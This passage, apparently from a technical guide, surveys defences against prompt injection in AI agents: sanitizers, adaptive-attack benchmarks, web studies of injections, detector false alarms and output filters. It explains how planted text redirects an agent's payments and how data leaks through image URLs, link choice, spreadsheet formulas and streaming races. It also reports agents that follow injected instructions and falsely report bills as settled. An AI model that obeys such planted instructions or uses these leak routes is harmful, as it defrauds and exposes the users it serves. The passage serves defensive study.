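2. A language model rewrites the text to neutralize every instruction. It can replace each one with a placeholder, rephrase it as a statement, or delete it.
3. The harness looks for its own instruction. If that is still there, something has interfered with the rewriting, and the agent halts.
4. A language model checks whether any instructions remain, first in the whole text and then, optionally, in separate chunks. If it finds one, the agent halts.
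5. The harness removes the placeholders and passes the rest to the agent.

The control instruction, an order to clean the windows, helps expose simple attacks on the filter. If the supplier's email gets the rewriting model to change nothing, the control also survives, and the harness can find it with an ordinary text search. To avoid this, an attacker would have to get the model to keep the planted sentence but still remove or alter the control.

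The harness can repeat the rewriting to catch instructions that an earlier pass missed. Walter and colleagues chose a single pass with placeholders and did not split the text into chunks, because extra passes and chunks generally reduced utility and the standard attacks already failed without them. Placeholders preserved the most utility under attack, and rephrasing preserved the least. Rephrasing sometimes left text that the classifier still treated as an instruction, and sometimes obscured the task.

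On GPT-4o, neither of two fixed attacks succeeded against this version, but the agent completed only 55.67% of tasks with no attack. Other groups found that undefended GPT-4o completed 69% to 83% of tasks on AgentDojo. The set-ups differed, but these figures suggest a larger loss of utility than the minor one the paper describes.

The attack success rate also leaves out the consequences of halting. The paper's threat model excludes attacks that only stop the agent. But one email that triggers a halt could delay the accounts department's payments for the whole week's batch unless the harness sets that email aside and continues.

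### CommandSans: tagging each token

CommandSans, a sanitizer built by Das and colleagues, is designed to avoid both the false alarms of blocking detectors and the vulnerability of filters that can follow instructions. It looks for any instruction addressed to an AI, harmful or not, based on the older security rule that data shouldn't contain executable commands. Such instructions can usually be recognized from their wording alone, while judging whether they are malicious depends on the user's task and who wrote the text.

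The sanitizer labels each token 1 if it belongs to such an instruction and 0 if it doesn't. In the supplier's email, the amount, due date and invoice number should be labeled 0, and every token of the sentence addressed to the assistant should be labeled 1. The harness deletes the tokens labeled 1 and passes on the rest unchanged, so a false positive may remove a few legitimate words but doesn't stop the agent.

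#### The training data

Das and colleagues used no attacks for the basic variant. They took 2,000 samples each from BFCL, a dataset about tool use, and OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. GPT-4 marked only passages that addressed an AI system, including direct commands, questions and descriptions of how an assistant should behave, and left quoted examples of prompts unmarked. The researchers manually reviewed 100 samples from each labeling run and found errors in fewer than 5% on average.

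Realistic examples of prompt injection are scarce, unlike ordinary instruction data. Many of the available attack datasets come from competitions, and their entries may look quite different from an instruction hidden in a supplier's email.

For an extended variant, the group added 5,431 synthetic tool results. They collected over 5,000 descriptions of real tools, had GPT-4.1 write plausible results for them, and inserted text from a collection of direct prompt injections into fields that an outsider could control. GPT-4 labeled only the instructions within that text. During training, they also inserted random characters and HTML tags, gradually increasing the amount to 20%, to help the tagger handle messy or disguised text.

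#### A model that cannot follow instructions

The tagger is a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder with 279 million parameters. For each token in a passage, the encoder produces a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of that token. A final layer turns each list into a probability for each of the two labels. The paper gives this size for both variants, although its appendix lists a larger version of XLM-RoBERTa for the basic one.

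Das and colleagues chose a small encoder for CommandSans partly for speed, but mainly because it can't carry out instructions. They had shown the danger of using a model that can, when an email containing a message to GPT-4 got their own labeling system to return the text with the real injection unmarked. CommandSans can't act on such a message because it only outputs labels. It should also mark the message for deletion, since the message is itself an instruction to an AI. Unusual wording can still make it choose the wrong label.

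Most tokens in a tool result don't belong to an instruction, and a tagger that always answered 0 would be right most of the time. The training loss corrects for this. For a passage of n tokens, it has the form

L = −(1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) log pᵢ,

where yᵢ is the correct label for token i, pᵢ is the probability that the tagger gives to that label, and w(yᵢ) is a weight that grows as the label becomes rarer. If one token in 20 belonged to an instruction, a mistake on such a token would count 19 times as much as a mistake on any other.

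The encoder can process at most 512 tokens at once. The software splits longer documents into overlapping windows, each starting 256 tokens after the previous one, so an instruction cut off at the end of one window should appear whole in the next, unless it is very long.

On text collected from AgentDojo runs, the extended variant found 90.5% of the tokens that GPT-4 had labeled as instructions, so about one in ten instruction tokens stayed in the text. Of the tokens the variant marked, 95.8% matched GPT-4's labels. A sentence fragment is less likely to hijack an agent than the whole sentence, which may be why the variant defended against attacks better than expected from its token scores.

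#### Results on AgentDojo

Das and colleagues compared their two variants with the blocking detector whose false alarms had stopped most legitimate work, and with a tagger trained to find malicious injections. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.07% | 46.89% | 34.67% |
| Blocking detector | 7.22% | 7.80% | 0.00% |
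| Tagger for malicious injections | 79.38% | 53.95% | 21.92% |
| CommandSans, basic | 74.23% | 63.01% | 5.80% |
| CommandSans, extended | 77.32% | 63.75% | 3.48% |

For the extended variant, the percentages mean that successful attacks fell from 329 to 33 across the 949 cases in the enlarged benchmark. The agent completed 75 of the 97 ordinary tasks with this variant and 67 with no defence. That gain of eight tasks could easily be chance. On two other models, utility fell by four or five percentage points, while attack success fell from 4.95% to 0.74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 16.02% to 0.84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

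The tagger for malicious injections is the most relevant to the central idea, and it did much worse. But the comparison is imperfect because that tagger was trained only on synthetic tool results, with whole passages labeled as malicious or harmless. Some of its weakness may come from the labels and data rather than from the goal of tagging malicious injections.

Results also differed by setting. In banking, the closest match to the accounts assistant, the extended variant cut attack success on GPT-4o from 62.5% to 2.08%. In travel, the extended variant left the rate at 11.43%, and the basic variant raised it to 22.14%. The paper doesn't explain the increase.

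All three agents ran on models that are now old, and the researchers tested them with one fixed attack. While developing the sanitizer, they also monitored its performance on text from AgentDojo, and one of the examples they gave GPT-4 to explain the labeling closely resembled the attack in the test. The figures are therefore good evidence that the method works on familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it would work on unfamiliar emails.

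Gaps also appeared on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables, news articles and code. Attack success fell from 57.1% to 13.8% with the basic variant but only to 26.5% with the extended one, even though the extended one had more training data. Neither variant reduced attack success much on questions about code, because the tagger removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

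In a small trial with expert attackers who could see which parts of their emails the sanitizer had deleted, the attack success rate fell from 34.37% to 2.82%. Most of the successful attacks exploited how the encoder splits words into tokens, and the extended variant later stopped those attacks. One of the 360 submissions got through by presenting its goal as a compliance rule, so it contained no direct command for the tagger to find.

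### Passing on only the data the task needs

Yu and colleagues observe that tools usually return more than the agent needs. In their method, a language model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits before the harness runs a tool. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits.

For the supplier's email, the list might contain an invoice number, an amount and a due date. The planted sentence fits none of them, so it never reaches the agent. But if the list also includes a bank account number, the attacker's account number may get through because it has the right format.

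Some tasks, such as summarizing an email, need free text. The harness gives this text to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the harness either rejects the text or asks the model to remove whatever triggered the call. In tests on AgentDojo with three open models, combining extraction with this check kept average attack success below 1%, with moderate utility. The check might also remove legitimate requests that trigger a tool call, such as a supplier asking for a copy of a receipt.

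### Rendering text as an image

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method called Pictionary. The harness turns each tool result into a picture of black text on a white background, without deleting anything, and gives the model the picture. The operator's rules and the user's request remain ordinary text. Like spotlighting, the method relies on the model treating marked content differently, but here the mark is the picture format, which an attacker can't imitate by typing.

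It works because developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely through text, while images mostly appear in training as things to describe. A test of this used 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as a request to answer in French and another to answer in German. Six models followed nearly all the instructions when given one at a time, whether as text or as an image. When a model received one instruction as text and the conflicting one as an image, it was between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text.

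The group then tested Pictionary on ten models. Against seven fixed attacks on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 29.2% to 7.7% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 83.1% to 41.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. No attack succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7 even without Pictionary. Changes in utility under attack ranged from a loss of 14.4 percentage points to a gain of 9.7. In the comparison with DataFilter, Pictionary let through 3.6% of attacks on each of three models. Attackers who adapt to the method succeed more often against several models, and rendering barely protects one of them.

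The supplier's whole email, including the planted sentence, would reach the assistant as a picture, and the assistant would have to read the invoice details from it. Models can misread exact strings of characters. On a benchmark of software repairs, where an edit has to match the existing code exactly, two of three models completed 9 or 10 percentage points fewer tasks when they received tool results as images. A misread account number can look plausible, so nobody may notice the error until a payment fails or goes to a stranger.

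Pictionary offers no protection if the invoice is a scanned document, because the planted sentence is already in an image. Its benefit may also shrink as developers train models to operate computers through screenshots. When the researchers fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions in image form, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

### When legitimate and planted instructions look alike

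AgentDojo includes an email with a to-do list for the week. The items are commands, and the agent may need them to do what the user asked. Wang and colleagues found that an early filter, which didn't receive the user's task, stopped every attack in AgentDojo by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. They gave DataFilter the task so that it could keep the relevant commands.

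Invoices raise the same difficulty in a milder form, because they are full of requests. Walter and colleagues note that changing "Please pay the amount..." to a statement that payment can be made caused some models to fail the task. Their method also tended to remove harmless remarks that begin with "Please note that". CommandSans should keep both, provided they are addressed to a person. But it would delete a legitimate line asking any automated system to send its payment confirmation to a particular address. On the SEP benchmark, the text that CommandSans produced matched the clean original exactly in 82% of samples.

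The agent may have no sign that the sanitizer has deleted text. If the deleted line said that an invoice replaces an earlier one, the agent could pay both. The harness can reduce this risk by keeping the original email, recording each deletion and showing the record to staff, but someone then has to read it.

Suppose the supplier really has changed banks and emails the accounts assistant its new account number. A thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could send the same sentence with a different number. If the user has asked only for this week's payments, DataFilter would probably delete both sentences. If the user has asked the assistant to update supplier records from recent emails, both sentences are relevant to the request, and DataFilter could keep them. CommandSans would probably delete both in either case. If it deletes the genuine one, the company keeps paying into an account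 that the supplier may have closed.

A better language model wouldn't solve this, because the words are the same and only the sender differs. Staff could check who sent the message by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

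## How well does sanitization hold against attackers who adapt?

Most published results for sanitizers come from tests against fixed attacks, like the ones in AgentDojo, but a real attacker whose first email fails can write another. An attack is adaptive if the attacker adjusts it in response to the defence.

A low success rate for fixed attacks doesn't show whether the sanitizer detects planted instructions in general or only the wording used in the test. PromptGuard, which detected little besides one stock phrase, would have looked excellent in a test where every attack used that phrase.

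### AutoDojo's adaptive attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces AgentDojo's fixed attacks with an automated attacker. The attacker controls one piece of text that the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review, but doesn't know the user's request or which defence is in place. Its only feedback is how many times the attack worked, which a thief could learn by counting the payments that arrive. A language model revises the text after each round, for six rounds.

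That would take a lot of effort against a single company. In banking, up to 16 user tasks could lead the agent to the same text, so six rounds could take as many as 96 runs. But an attacker could practice on their own copy of a commercial agent before sending anything to the target.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings, which together contain 389 attack cases. Six of the defences act on what the model reads. Three of these, PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI, are small classifiers, and the harness deleted each sentence they flagged. Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE limit the agent's actions instead. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with the newer GPT-5.4 mini in the last column:

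| Defence | Utility, no attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 8.7% |
| Warning before each tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 2.1% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 5.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 2.8% |
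| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 1.8% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases overall and 56.3% in banking. In one banking case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard deleted nearly all of the fixed attack and left the agent nothing to act on. It let the adapted version through unchanged because no sentence in it read as an instruction. The agent then paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. The accounts assistant could make the same mistake if its payment system accepted new accounts.

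The attacker didn't need much time or information. Its success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds and only 30.8% after 12. When the attacker also learned PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, the rate fell to 23.4%, largely because the revised text got past the classifier but had less influence on the agent. PIGuard's developers could retrain it on the successful attacks, but Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could then run the same search against the new version.

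For some weak defences, the adaptive rate in the table is lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required every adaptive attack to be new text. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better guide to the danger, and a more persistent attacker might exceed it. Ma and colleagues also ran each test only once and report no margins of error, so small differences between defences mean little.

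Changing the model helped more than adding any of the six defences that act on text. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.7% of cases against GPT-5.4 mini with no defence, and more often against GPT-4o-mini with any of the six. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so even a sanitizer that did nothing would look nearly perfect in that test.

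Limits on actions held up better than filters, but some greatly reduced the agent's utility. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent lost more than half of its utility. Progent reduced utility by 3.5 percentage points in the same test. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the same model's utility from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE did well on both benchmarks, but several AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE.

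*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports a harsher test in which attackers had full knowledge of each defence and ample resources. Most of the defences based on prompts or filters failed more than 90% of the time.

### Vague requests

An agent is easier to mislead when the user leaves more of the task to the documents it reads. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the request specifies:

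| What the user specifies | Example | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the action nor its details | Do everything on a to-do list | 66.7% |
| The action, but not all its details | Pay the bill in a given file | 23.2% |
| The action and all its details | Change an address to the one stated | 13.9% |

These rates are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking, with no defence. The first comes from a single user task paired with nine attacker goals, so it is six successes out of nine. AgentDyn has more tasks of this kind, with 114 attack cases. Its adaptive attacks on undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 52.6% of cases when the user left the action open, 65.5% when the user left only details open, and 23.6% when the user specified everything. Full specification seems to help, but the evidence for a difference between the other two is weaker. In AgentDyn's everyday-assistant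 setting, full specification made little difference, apparently because the agent read much the same material whatever the user asked.

Filters that look for instructions don't stop all adaptive attacks. When the user has told the agent to take its actions from a document, planted text can affect the agent without looking like an instruction. With the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases when the user left the action open and 17.3% when the user specified everything.

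When staff ask the assistant to prepare this week's payments, they specify the action but let the suppliers' emails determine the amounts and payees. When they ask it to deal with whatever the suppliers have sent, they let the emails determine the action too. Staff could make the assistant safer by always making specific requests, but they would lose some of the convenience that led the company to install it.

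DataFilter compares text with the user's request, so a vague request gives it less to compare against. Copty and colleagues gave a sanitizer both the request and a profile of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks and limits. This sanitizer protected the agent in 85% of cases, compared with 78% for DataFilter, with similar utility. A profile of the accounts assistant could rule out changes to bank details even if a user worded the request broadly.

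### Repeated attempts

With CommandSans in place, one fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 3.48% of cases. Suppose an attacker sends 20 emails, and each one independently has that chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0348)²⁰ = 51%.

As with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The 3.48% comes from 33 successful attacks in 949 cases. If the agent always failed in those 33 cases and never in the others, sending more emails of the same kind would not help the attacker. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the calculation suggests.

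*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attacks in 21 scenarios. An automated attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the agent's earlier responses, while the agent started each round with no memory of earlier rounds. Only 0–1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, but 7.9–16.8% succeeded within 15. A constant 1% chance per round would give a 14% chance of success over 15 independent rounds, so these totals don't show how much of the increase came from learning rather than from repeated attempts.

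The failures were also uneven across scenarios. In a conference abstract with slightly different totals, Jain and colleagues report that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3% of the time overall but 60% of the time in one scenario. The margin of error for that scenario runs from 36% to 80%, but attacks on two other models each succeeded only 7% of the time in the same scenario.

### Injections on real websites

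Attackers on the public web have so far been less skilled than the ones in these experiments. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched the archive for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away from a site. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and most looked like experiments or pranks. The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

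A larger academic search had similar results. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl and results from two other search services. They confirmed 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and only 13 were meant to extract confidential data.

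Forcepoint, a security company, found ten injections on live websites and listed several stock phrases that such attacks share. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one of the ten was designed to make an agent with payment access send $5,000 through PayPal.

A simple pattern matcher would catch many of these injections. But Google and Khodayari et al. found theirs by searching for familiar phrases, so they would have missed an injection in unusual wording. Their results show that crude attacks are common among the injections they could find, but not that skilled attacks are rare. Both studies also covered public web pages, so they would have missed injections sent by email, which is probably how someone would try to redirect a company's payments to a supplier.

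Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 pages, each with a different injection, and gave them to 13 models in several formats to summarize. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% of runs with HTML. Most of the injections were hidden from human readers, and the HTML preserved signs of this that the plain text lost. The comparison makes HTML look safer than it is, though, because 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model.

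Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8.0% of injections in plain text. In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

### When most alarms are false

Injections are rare in ordinary documents, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of documents that contain an injection, r the detector's recall (the share of injections it catches), and f its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

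rp / [rp + f(1 − p)].

Suppose the accounts assistant reads 10,000 documents, five of which contain an injection, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the detector correctly flags 4.75 documents (0.95 × 5) and wrongly flags 99.95 (0.01 × 9,995). About 1 in 22 alarms is correct (4.75 of 104.7).

Better recall would hardly change this. Even if a detector caught all five injections, only about 1 in 21 of its alarms would be correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one harmless document in 2,100, for half the alarms to be correct.

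On the open web, false alarms could make up a far larger share of all alarms. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, or about one page in 124,000. If that were the true rate, only about 1 in 1,300 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The true share of correct alarms may be higher, because an agent doesn't read pages at random and the search missed some injections. But harmless matches were also a problem in practice. Google found that most matches in a simple search were harmless, many of them in articles about prompt injection. Of the phrases that Khodayari and colleagues matched in Common Crawl, 43% were real injections.

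### Protection at the expense of useful work

PIGuard's developers trained it not to raise false alarms over individual trigger words, and released a set of harmless prompts containing such words to test for the problem. It still interfered with a great deal of ordinary work in AutoDojo's tests. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more capable model that Ma and colleagues tested separately, PIGuard reduced utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. It stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases. With no defence, the fixed attack had succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, so the company would give up more than a third of the agent's useful work for limited extra protection.

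The damage depended heavily on the kind of work. These are the numbers of tasks that a smaller model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, completed with no attack under way:

| Setting | No defence | With PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Slack | 20 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Travel | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to filters deleting harmless content that the agent needs. A company that tried PIGuard only on payments might see no drop in completed tasks, then find that the same agent could no longer plan a business trip. Adaptive attacks also got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini most often in banking, so completing every payment task is little evidence of security.

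*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) compared different guards on the same agent, which ran on a model of about 4 billion parameters that Alias Robotics built for security work. The agent attempted each of 32 AgentDojo tasks once without an attack and twice with a fixed attack. The guards checked tool results and any action that would change data.

Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 tasks when there was no attack, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. A fast classifier built into the model cut successful attacks to four, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. When the model instead wrote out a judgment of each item, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A pattern matcher stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, down from 42 without a guard.

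This was a small test by the model's developer, and an adaptive attacker might have done better against all three guards. The drop from 23 tasks to 13 doesn't depend on how good the attacks were, because those runs contained no attacks. The written judgments barely reduced the number of completed tasks, so a guard can be selective, but a difference of one task could easily be chance.

Part of the difficulty is choosing the score at which the guard should block a text. Mayoral-Vilches also tested the fast classifier on 165 attacks and 70 harmless texts. Given a random attack and a random harmless text, it assigned the attack the higher score 99.8% of the time. But most attacks scored below the threshold of 0.5 he had set in advance, so the guard blocked only 21 of the 165. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught 88 with no false alarms, but he worked that out after seeing the results. Seventy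 harmless texts are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since a detector that wrongly flagged 4% of such texts would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 70.

A larger model from the same company, using its own classifier and the same threshold, blocked 145 of the 165 attacks. Each attack was inside a document the agent needed for its task, and the guard withheld the whole document. Completed tasks fell from 154 to 17.

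## What can an output filter catch, and what does it miss?

An output filter checks what the model produces before it reaches a person, a browser or a tool. If the planted sentence in the supplier's email gets past every sanitizer and the accounts assistant writes a reply containing another supplier's bank details, a filter can still hold the reply back without recognizing the planted sentence. It can also hold back a reply when there is no attacker and the assistant has attached the wrong statement by mistake. Google's *Controls*, a list of safeguards for AI systems, recommends such filtering against leaks and unauthorized actions as well as prompt injection.

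### Replies, links and tool calls

A reply does harm when its reader learns something they shouldn't. Replies are the easiest output to check because the harness usually has the whole text and the reader's identity.

Links and images can leak data to someone who never sees the reply. To display an image, a browser requests it from a web address, and that address can contain data. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, explained that a hijacked ChatGPT could put private data into an image address, and the browser would then send that data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

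When an agent calls a tool, the output filter has to check the call's arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. If the agent emails a payment reminder that contains leaked data, it may tell the user only that it sent the reminder, so a filter that checks only replies would miss the leak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested one filter on arguments, the Minimizer.

### Matching secrets and identifiers

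The simplest filter looks for text that the company knows is sensitive. It can search for an exact secret, such as the password to the payment system, or for any string in the format of a bank account number. Many identifiers contain check digits, which help the filter ignore other long numbers. To test an IBAN, the international format for bank accounts, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A with 10, B with 11 and so on), and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. Only about one random string in 97 passes this test.

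A letter to a supplier may properly include that supplier's own account number, so a valid account number is not always a leak. The filter should compare the number with the recipient's record and stop the letter only if the number belongs to someone else.

Like a pattern matcher that looks for injections, this kind of filter catches only the patterns it was written to match. It would miss an account number written out in words or split between two emails. It would also let through a sentence telling one supplier that a competitor charges 10% less.

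### Content classifiers

A content classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as confidential pricing. It could catch the remark about the competitor, but it can also flag harmless replies. Because leaks are rare, most of its alarms may be false, as with injection detectors.

A classifier that sees only the output can also miss its meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could set up a code earlier in the conversation, so that the model's answer used innocent words for forbidden things. The Anthropic researchers replaced the separate checks on input and output with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. For an agent, this means the classifier also reads the attacker's text, which is the same drawback as sanitizing with a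 language model.

### Rules for links

A company could let the agent open only links to trusted sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons this isn't enough. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A crawler, which finds and records public web pages, builds an index without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically, because an address that became public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. In some cases, OpenAI shows the user what information would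 go to the third party and asks for confirmation.

Microsoft took a blunter approach in May 2023. It added a setting to Bing Chat's web page that told the browser not to load images in general, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's blog post. A rule like this works whatever the model writes, but it also blocks harmless images.

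A browser rule doesn't help if another program fetches the link, and messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram often do this to show a preview. PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the sanitizer, warns that data can therefore leak as soon as an agent's reply arrives. As a simple remedy, Willison (2024) reports that software posting a message to Slack can switch off previews for it.

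### Active content

Some output is active content, meaning text that other software runs, such as a script in a web page. A filter can delete this content or escape it, which means rewriting special characters so that the software displays them as ordinary text. In HTML, for example, every tag begins with "<", so the filter replaces each "<" with a code that the browser displays as "<" but doesn't treat as the start of a tag.

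Spreadsheets need similar care, because a cell that begins with an equals sign is usually a formula. The Hacker News describes a flaw called CellShock, in which untrusted text could make Claude for Excel write formulas that sent data from the user's file to an attacker.

Escaping is reliable because it treats every script as text to display, so the filter doesn't have to determine whether a script is harmful. But if the user has asked for a working formula, escaping would disable it, so the filter has to check what the formula does instead.

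### Delay or partial exposure

Most chat products stream their replies, showing each part as the model generates it. A filter that checks only the complete reply can block all of it, but the user sees nothing until then. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token reply would take 12 seconds to appear. If the filter checked batches of 25 tokens, the first words would appear after half a second plus the time the check takes.

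When a filter checks a response in batches, the user may already have seen the earlier batches by the time a later one reveals a problem. For example, the assistant might show a user a list of payments and only then name the supplier they belong to, who is someone else. The filter also has to check each batch together with earlier ones, or it would miss an account number split between two of them.

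Cunningham and colleagues' classifier checks batches in this way, and one flag blocks everything that follows. In tests on stored attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the answer. They acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success.

A filter can remove an image too late to prevent a leak, because the browser may already have sent a request for it when its address appeared. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* attributes a 2026 flaw called SearchLeak to this kind of race between the filter and the browser during streaming, though the blog is little known and its account may be unreliable.

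Tool calls avoid this trade-off, because the harness needs the complete arguments before it can run the function. A harness could therefore stream low-risk text to the user while holding back links, images and tool calls until it has checked them.

### Two failures disclosed in January 2026

In 2025, the security company Radware showed that a hostile email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a user's inbox by adding it to a web address. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports that Radware researcher Zvika Babo then got data out without breaking this rule. ChatGPT opened the addresses unchanged, but its choice of which ones to open revealed the data.

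An agent can leak private information through its choice of which unaltered address to open, though OpenAI's rule was based on the opposite assumption. A choice among N addresses can reveal up to log₂N bits. A choice between two can reveal one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question such as whether the company is late in paying a particular supplier. A random ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits (log₂10¹⁰ = 33.2), so limiting the number of addresses an agent can open would limit the leak without eliminating it.

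Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, and SecurityWeek dates the fix to 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*, ChatGPT no longer opens links from emails except in limited cases, such as when a link appears in a well-known public index. OpenAI publicly described a similar rule later in January.

Embrace The Red calls the index a significant improvement but says small leaks are still possible because the index may include an attacker's own pages. The post suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. It also warns that a good check helps only where developers use it. An earlier version of OpenAI's link check was missing from the company's macOS and iOS apps.

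The other disclosure concerned Microsoft's Copilot. The Hacker News reports that researchers at the security company Varonis could steal data from a user who had clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link. Copilot's safeguard against leaks applied only to the first request, so later requests could carry the data out, even after the user had closed the chat.

This kind of safeguard works only if the first request reveals everything that will follow. Varonis pointed out that the attacker's server supplied the later instructions, so inspecting the opening prompt couldn't show which data would leave. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, though The Hacker News doesn't explain how. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for business customers, was not vulnerable. To avoid the same gap, the accounts assistant's harness would have to send every output through the filter, including retries and calls made after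 the user has left.

### Meaning, context and later use

OpenAI and Microsoft could fix those flaws, but filters also have limits that no fix can remove. A filter inspects text, but the harm depends on what the text means, who receives it and what happens next. A database command that deletes every supplier without a recent invoice is valid code, and it could be what the user wanted or a disastrous mistake. Chu notes that planted content can stay in an agent's long-term memory for weeks before it influences an action. When the accounts assistant saves a note about a supplier's preferred bank, the filter may treat it as routine record-keeping.

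*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives formal arguments for these difficulties. It distinguishes syntactic rules, which ban particular strings, from semantic rules, which ban particular meanings. A filter can always check whether a reply contains a listed account number, but it can't always determine whether the reply reveals that number in another form.

#### Code

The argument about code uses Rice's theorem. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can block every harmful program without ever blocking a harmless one.

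The theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice. A filter can avoid the problem by rejecting every program it can't analyse. The accounts company could limit the assistant to database commands that only read records, but the assistant could then no longer use helpful commands that change them.

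#### Disguised text

A second argument covers ordinary text of limited length. It relies on three assumptions:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as a cipher.
2. The recipient may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter has no way to tell.
3. If a text is forbidden, a disguised version is also forbidden for anyone who can reverse the disguise.

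Suppose y is a forbidden text, such as another supplier's account number, and z is a permitted one, such as "Thank you for your invoice." Some reversible transformation turns y into z. When the filter receives z, it can't determine whether z is a transformed version of y, so under the third assumption it has to block z. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

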